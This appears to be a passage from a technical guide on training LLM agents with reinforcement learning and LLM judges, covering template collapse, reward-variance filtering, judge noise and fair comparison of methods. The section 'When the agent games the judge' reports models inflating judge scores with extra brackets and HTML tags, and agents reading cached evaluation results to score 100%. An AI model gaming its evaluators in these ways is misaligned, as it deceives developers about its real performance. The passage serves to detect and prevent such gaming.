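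$$\hat I = \mathrm{mean}\left[\frac{1}{|Z|}\left(\log \pi_\theta(Z \mid X_{\text{own}}) - \log \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}\pi_\theta(Z \mid X_j)\right)\right]$$

P is the number of questions and |Z| is the length of the reasoning in tokens. If the reasoning is a template, it is equally probable after any question, so the difference is near zero. A simpler version counts how often the reasoning is most probable after the question the agent was answering. With 64 questions, this would happen 1.6% of the time for a template.

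In training without filtering, this measure fell before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs, the best version of the measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. A correlation of 0.39 is modest, so the measure is more useful as an early warning than as a substitute for testing the agent. Checking the output format did not help, because some runs kept nearly perfect formatting while their reasoning did not depend on the question.

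### Why reward variance matters

Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to questions on which all attempts earn similar rewards. For each question x, they prove that

$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{RV}(x)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\|^2}$$

The left side is the size of the task gradient, which is the gradient that comes from rewards. RV(x) is the variance of observed rewards among attempts at the question, and the last factor is the typical size of the gradient that makes an attempt z more likely. The task gradient is the average of an advantage times such a gradient, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its size is at most the product of their typical sizes. √RV is 0.5 when half the attempts succeed and 0.10 when 1% do, so the limit is five times lower at 1%.

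The drift penalty, and the entropy bonus that many systems add, don't depend on rewards, so they can dominate the update when the rewards for a question vary little. They push the agent toward the same kind of reasoning whatever the question.

To check this, Wang and colleagues sorted questions into six equal groups by reward variance. The task gradient grew with the variance, while the gradient from the penalty and bonus stayed flat. For the group with the lowest variance, the paper's text describes task gradients that nearly vanish, but a caption describes substantial ones that carry almost no useful signal. GRPO could produce the gradients described in the caption, because it divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges small reward differences and cancels the effect of reward variance in the bound.

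Training on different questions gave more direct evidence. The questions were ranked by reward variance and divided into quarters, and four Sokoban agents each trained on a different quarter. The agents trained on the two higher-variance quarters reached success rates of 21.1% and 19.5%, and the other two reached 10.7% and 11.0%.

### Filtering tasks by reward variance

*RAGEN-2* therefore ranks the questions in each batch by reward variance and keeps the fewest that together account for 90% of the total. This goes further than discarding uniform groups. Suppose a batch has eight questions with eight attempts each. Four questions have four successes each (variance 0.25), one has a single success (0.11) and three have none (0). The first four account for 1.00 of the total of 1.11, just over 90%, so the filter drops the question with one success as well as the three with none. When rewards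 are sparse, the developer may want to keep that question.

With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter model, filtering raised the best success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%, and the average over four tasks by 6.9 points. With GRPO, the paper reports an average gain of 3.7 points, but its figures for the four tasks give an average gain of only 2.4 points. In a separate comparison on Sokoban, filtering shortened each training cycle by 26% to 41%, because each update used fewer attempts.

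Filtering works best when reward variance differs widely between questions. In one FrozenLake setup, the standard deviation of these variances was only a third of their mean, and filtering lowered success by 5 points. A developer can calculate this ratio from a single batch before training.

### When the filter selects noise

High reward variance helps only if it reflects differences in quality. Wang and colleagues tested this by making FrozenLake more random. Filtering kept a clear advantage up to 50% randomness but lost it at 80% to 100%. A noisy judge should cause the same problem, because its errors also raise the observed variance.

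The judge in the earlier example passes 30% of bad reports and fails 20% of good ones. If a share s of the reports are good, it passes a share q = 0.3 + 0.5s of all reports. The variance of its verdicts is q(1 − q), as *Rate or Fate?* shows.

| True success rate | Variance, perfect verdicts | Variance, noisy judge | Part due to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
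| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |

With perfect verdicts, the filter would drop questions that the agent always or never answers correctly. But this judge's errors make a question the agent never answers correctly look almost as useful as one it answers correctly half the time.

A second bound in *RAGEN-2* doesn't solve the problem. It limits the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio, measured in standard deviations, to √G × √RV/σ, where G is the number of attempts, RV is the reward variance, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward noise. But RV includes σ², so the limit never falls below √G. For 8 attempts, the limit is at least 2.8, even if the attempts are equally good and the true ratio is zero.

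Having the judge score each attempt twice, in separate calls, can show what the filter is selecting. The independent errors in the two scores are uncorrelated, so the covariance between the first and second scores within a group estimates the variance due to quality, shown in the last column of the table. This estimate also includes variance from errors that the judge repeats whenever it reads the same text.

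One group of 8 attempts is too small for this, because the estimate has a standard error of about 0.09, more than the largest value in that column. The developer can average the estimates over 50 questions that the filter kept and, separately, over 50 that it dropped, which reduces the standard error to about 0.013 for each set. Each attempt needs two new judge scores, because the filter used the original scores to choose the questions, so the check takes 1,600 judge calls. If the covariance isn't clearly higher for the kept questions than for the dropped ones, the filter is mostly selecting noise and the developer should turn it off.

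### Why to measure the judge again

The judge's signal-to-noise ratio falls as the agent's attempts become more alike. Late in *RAGEN-2*'s training runs, there were more and more questions on which the agent's attempts all received nearly the same reward.

Judge noise can hide this change. *RAGEN-2* stops training when reward variance stays below 10% of its starting level for five cycles in a row. If the judge's ratio of signal variance to noise variance starts at 0.5, the observed variance would fall only to 67% of its starting level even if all real differences between attempts disappeared. With constant noise, the rule can stop training only if the ratio starts above 9. The developer should instead apply the rule to the signal variance, estimated by rescoring attempts at regular points in the run.

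The agent may also start to produce work unlike anything in the judge's original test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge prompt that matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. Experts should therefore label some recent attempts as well as those from the pilot.

### When the agent games the judge

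When a judge overrates some feature of a response, training makes that feature more common, and scores rise without the work improving. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues documented this on grade-school mathematics in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Their judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, was given the correct answer and rated each response from 1 to 5. As they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the judge's scores climbed sharply, but accuracy peaked early and then fell. The trained model had learned to add excessive brackets and new HTML tags.

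A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 37.5% of the test problems before training and 1.9% after training with the judge. When a program checked the answers instead, it reached 72.9%. In training with the judge, penalizing drift from the starting model gave 55.5%, and penalizing large gradients gave 67.8%. The gradient norm rose as the model began gaming the judge, so it can serve as a warning. But Ackermann and colleagues caution that an agent could settle on wrong behavior where gradients are small, in which case the norm would give no warning.

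An agent with tools can also game its evaluation by finding the answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents with file access found the cached results of earlier evaluations. Runs that exploited them scored 100% on all six test suites, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

The most reliable check is to test the agent on tasks that a program can grade and that the agent never trains on. For the research agent, these could be 100 questions with short, known answers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tests its models on 100 problems twice every 10 training cycles. It counts only the increase in gaming since the start, which excludes the judge's initial mistakes.

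If no program can check the work, a judge not used in training may reveal gaming. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models earned near-perfect scores from the judges that trained them. A stronger judge found severe gaming in the models whose training judges didn't reason before scoring. It gave models trained by reasoning judges increasingly high scores, which rose much faster after about 700 to 1,000 cycles. Two judges can share a weakness, so a sudden jump like this is a good reason for people to read the highest-scoring attempts. They should also read attempts on which the judges disagree.

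### Testing a claimed improvement

Two runs of the same method can end with quite different agents, because the random seed changes which attempts the agent makes and learns from. Verma measured a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between runs. The standard formula then gives the number of runs needed for each method:

| True improvement | Runs per method |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 |
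| 3 points | 44 |
| 2 points | 99 |

With three runs per method, a comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Testing one agent on more questions doesn't replace repeated training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one training recipe with new seeds and found that training variation was about twice as large as the usual error bar.

The seed can reverse a result. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained three models with each of two rewards and measured how strongly their behavior depended on their reasoning. The results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 with a reward for accuracy, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 with a reward for faithful reasoning. Comparing only one run from each reward could have favored either one.

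Methods should also be compared at equal compute, including judge calls. Suppose a judge scores all 10 steps of each attempt, and each call takes a tenth as much compute as an attempt. Judging then doubles the compute per attempt, so a method with 8 judged attempts per question should be compared with an outcome-only baseline that gets 16. If a judge also decides the outcome, those calls must count toward the baseline's compute too. A third run with the judge's step scores shuffled within each group would show whether it matters which step gets which score, or only how spread out the scores are.

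Published work often falls short of these standards. Zhang's survey audited 42 papers on credit assignment:

| What the paper reported | Papers |
|---|---|
| A comparable baseline that rewards whole attempts | 40 |
| Fully equal models, data and budgets | 19 |
| The added cost as a number | 21 |
| Results from repeated training | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

These papers are not a random sample, so the counts may not hold for the whole field. Only 9 of the 27 papers on agents or multi-agent systems included repeated training runs. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), a paper on agent training, still bases each of its main results on a single run, though it adds some two-run comparisons in an appendix. Zhang recommends at least three runs. Three are enough to show that a method is unstable but not to confirm a small gain.

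The final evaluator should not be used for training, tuning the judge's prompt or choosing which checkpoint to test. Choosing each method's best checkpoint by its test score would favor methods whose scores fluctuate more.

### Checklist

- Before training, set aside tasks that a program can grade, and fix the rule for choosing the final checkpoint.
- Every few cycles, log the reward spread, entropy, gradient norm and dependence of the reasoning on the question.
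- At regular points, rescore recent attempts, run the verifiable tasks and have people read the highest-scoring work.
- If using a variance filter, check that the tasks it keeps have more signal than those it drops.
- At the end, compare several runs per method with an outcome-only baseline that had the same total compute.
- Report every run, the cost of judging and the results from an evaluator that training never used.
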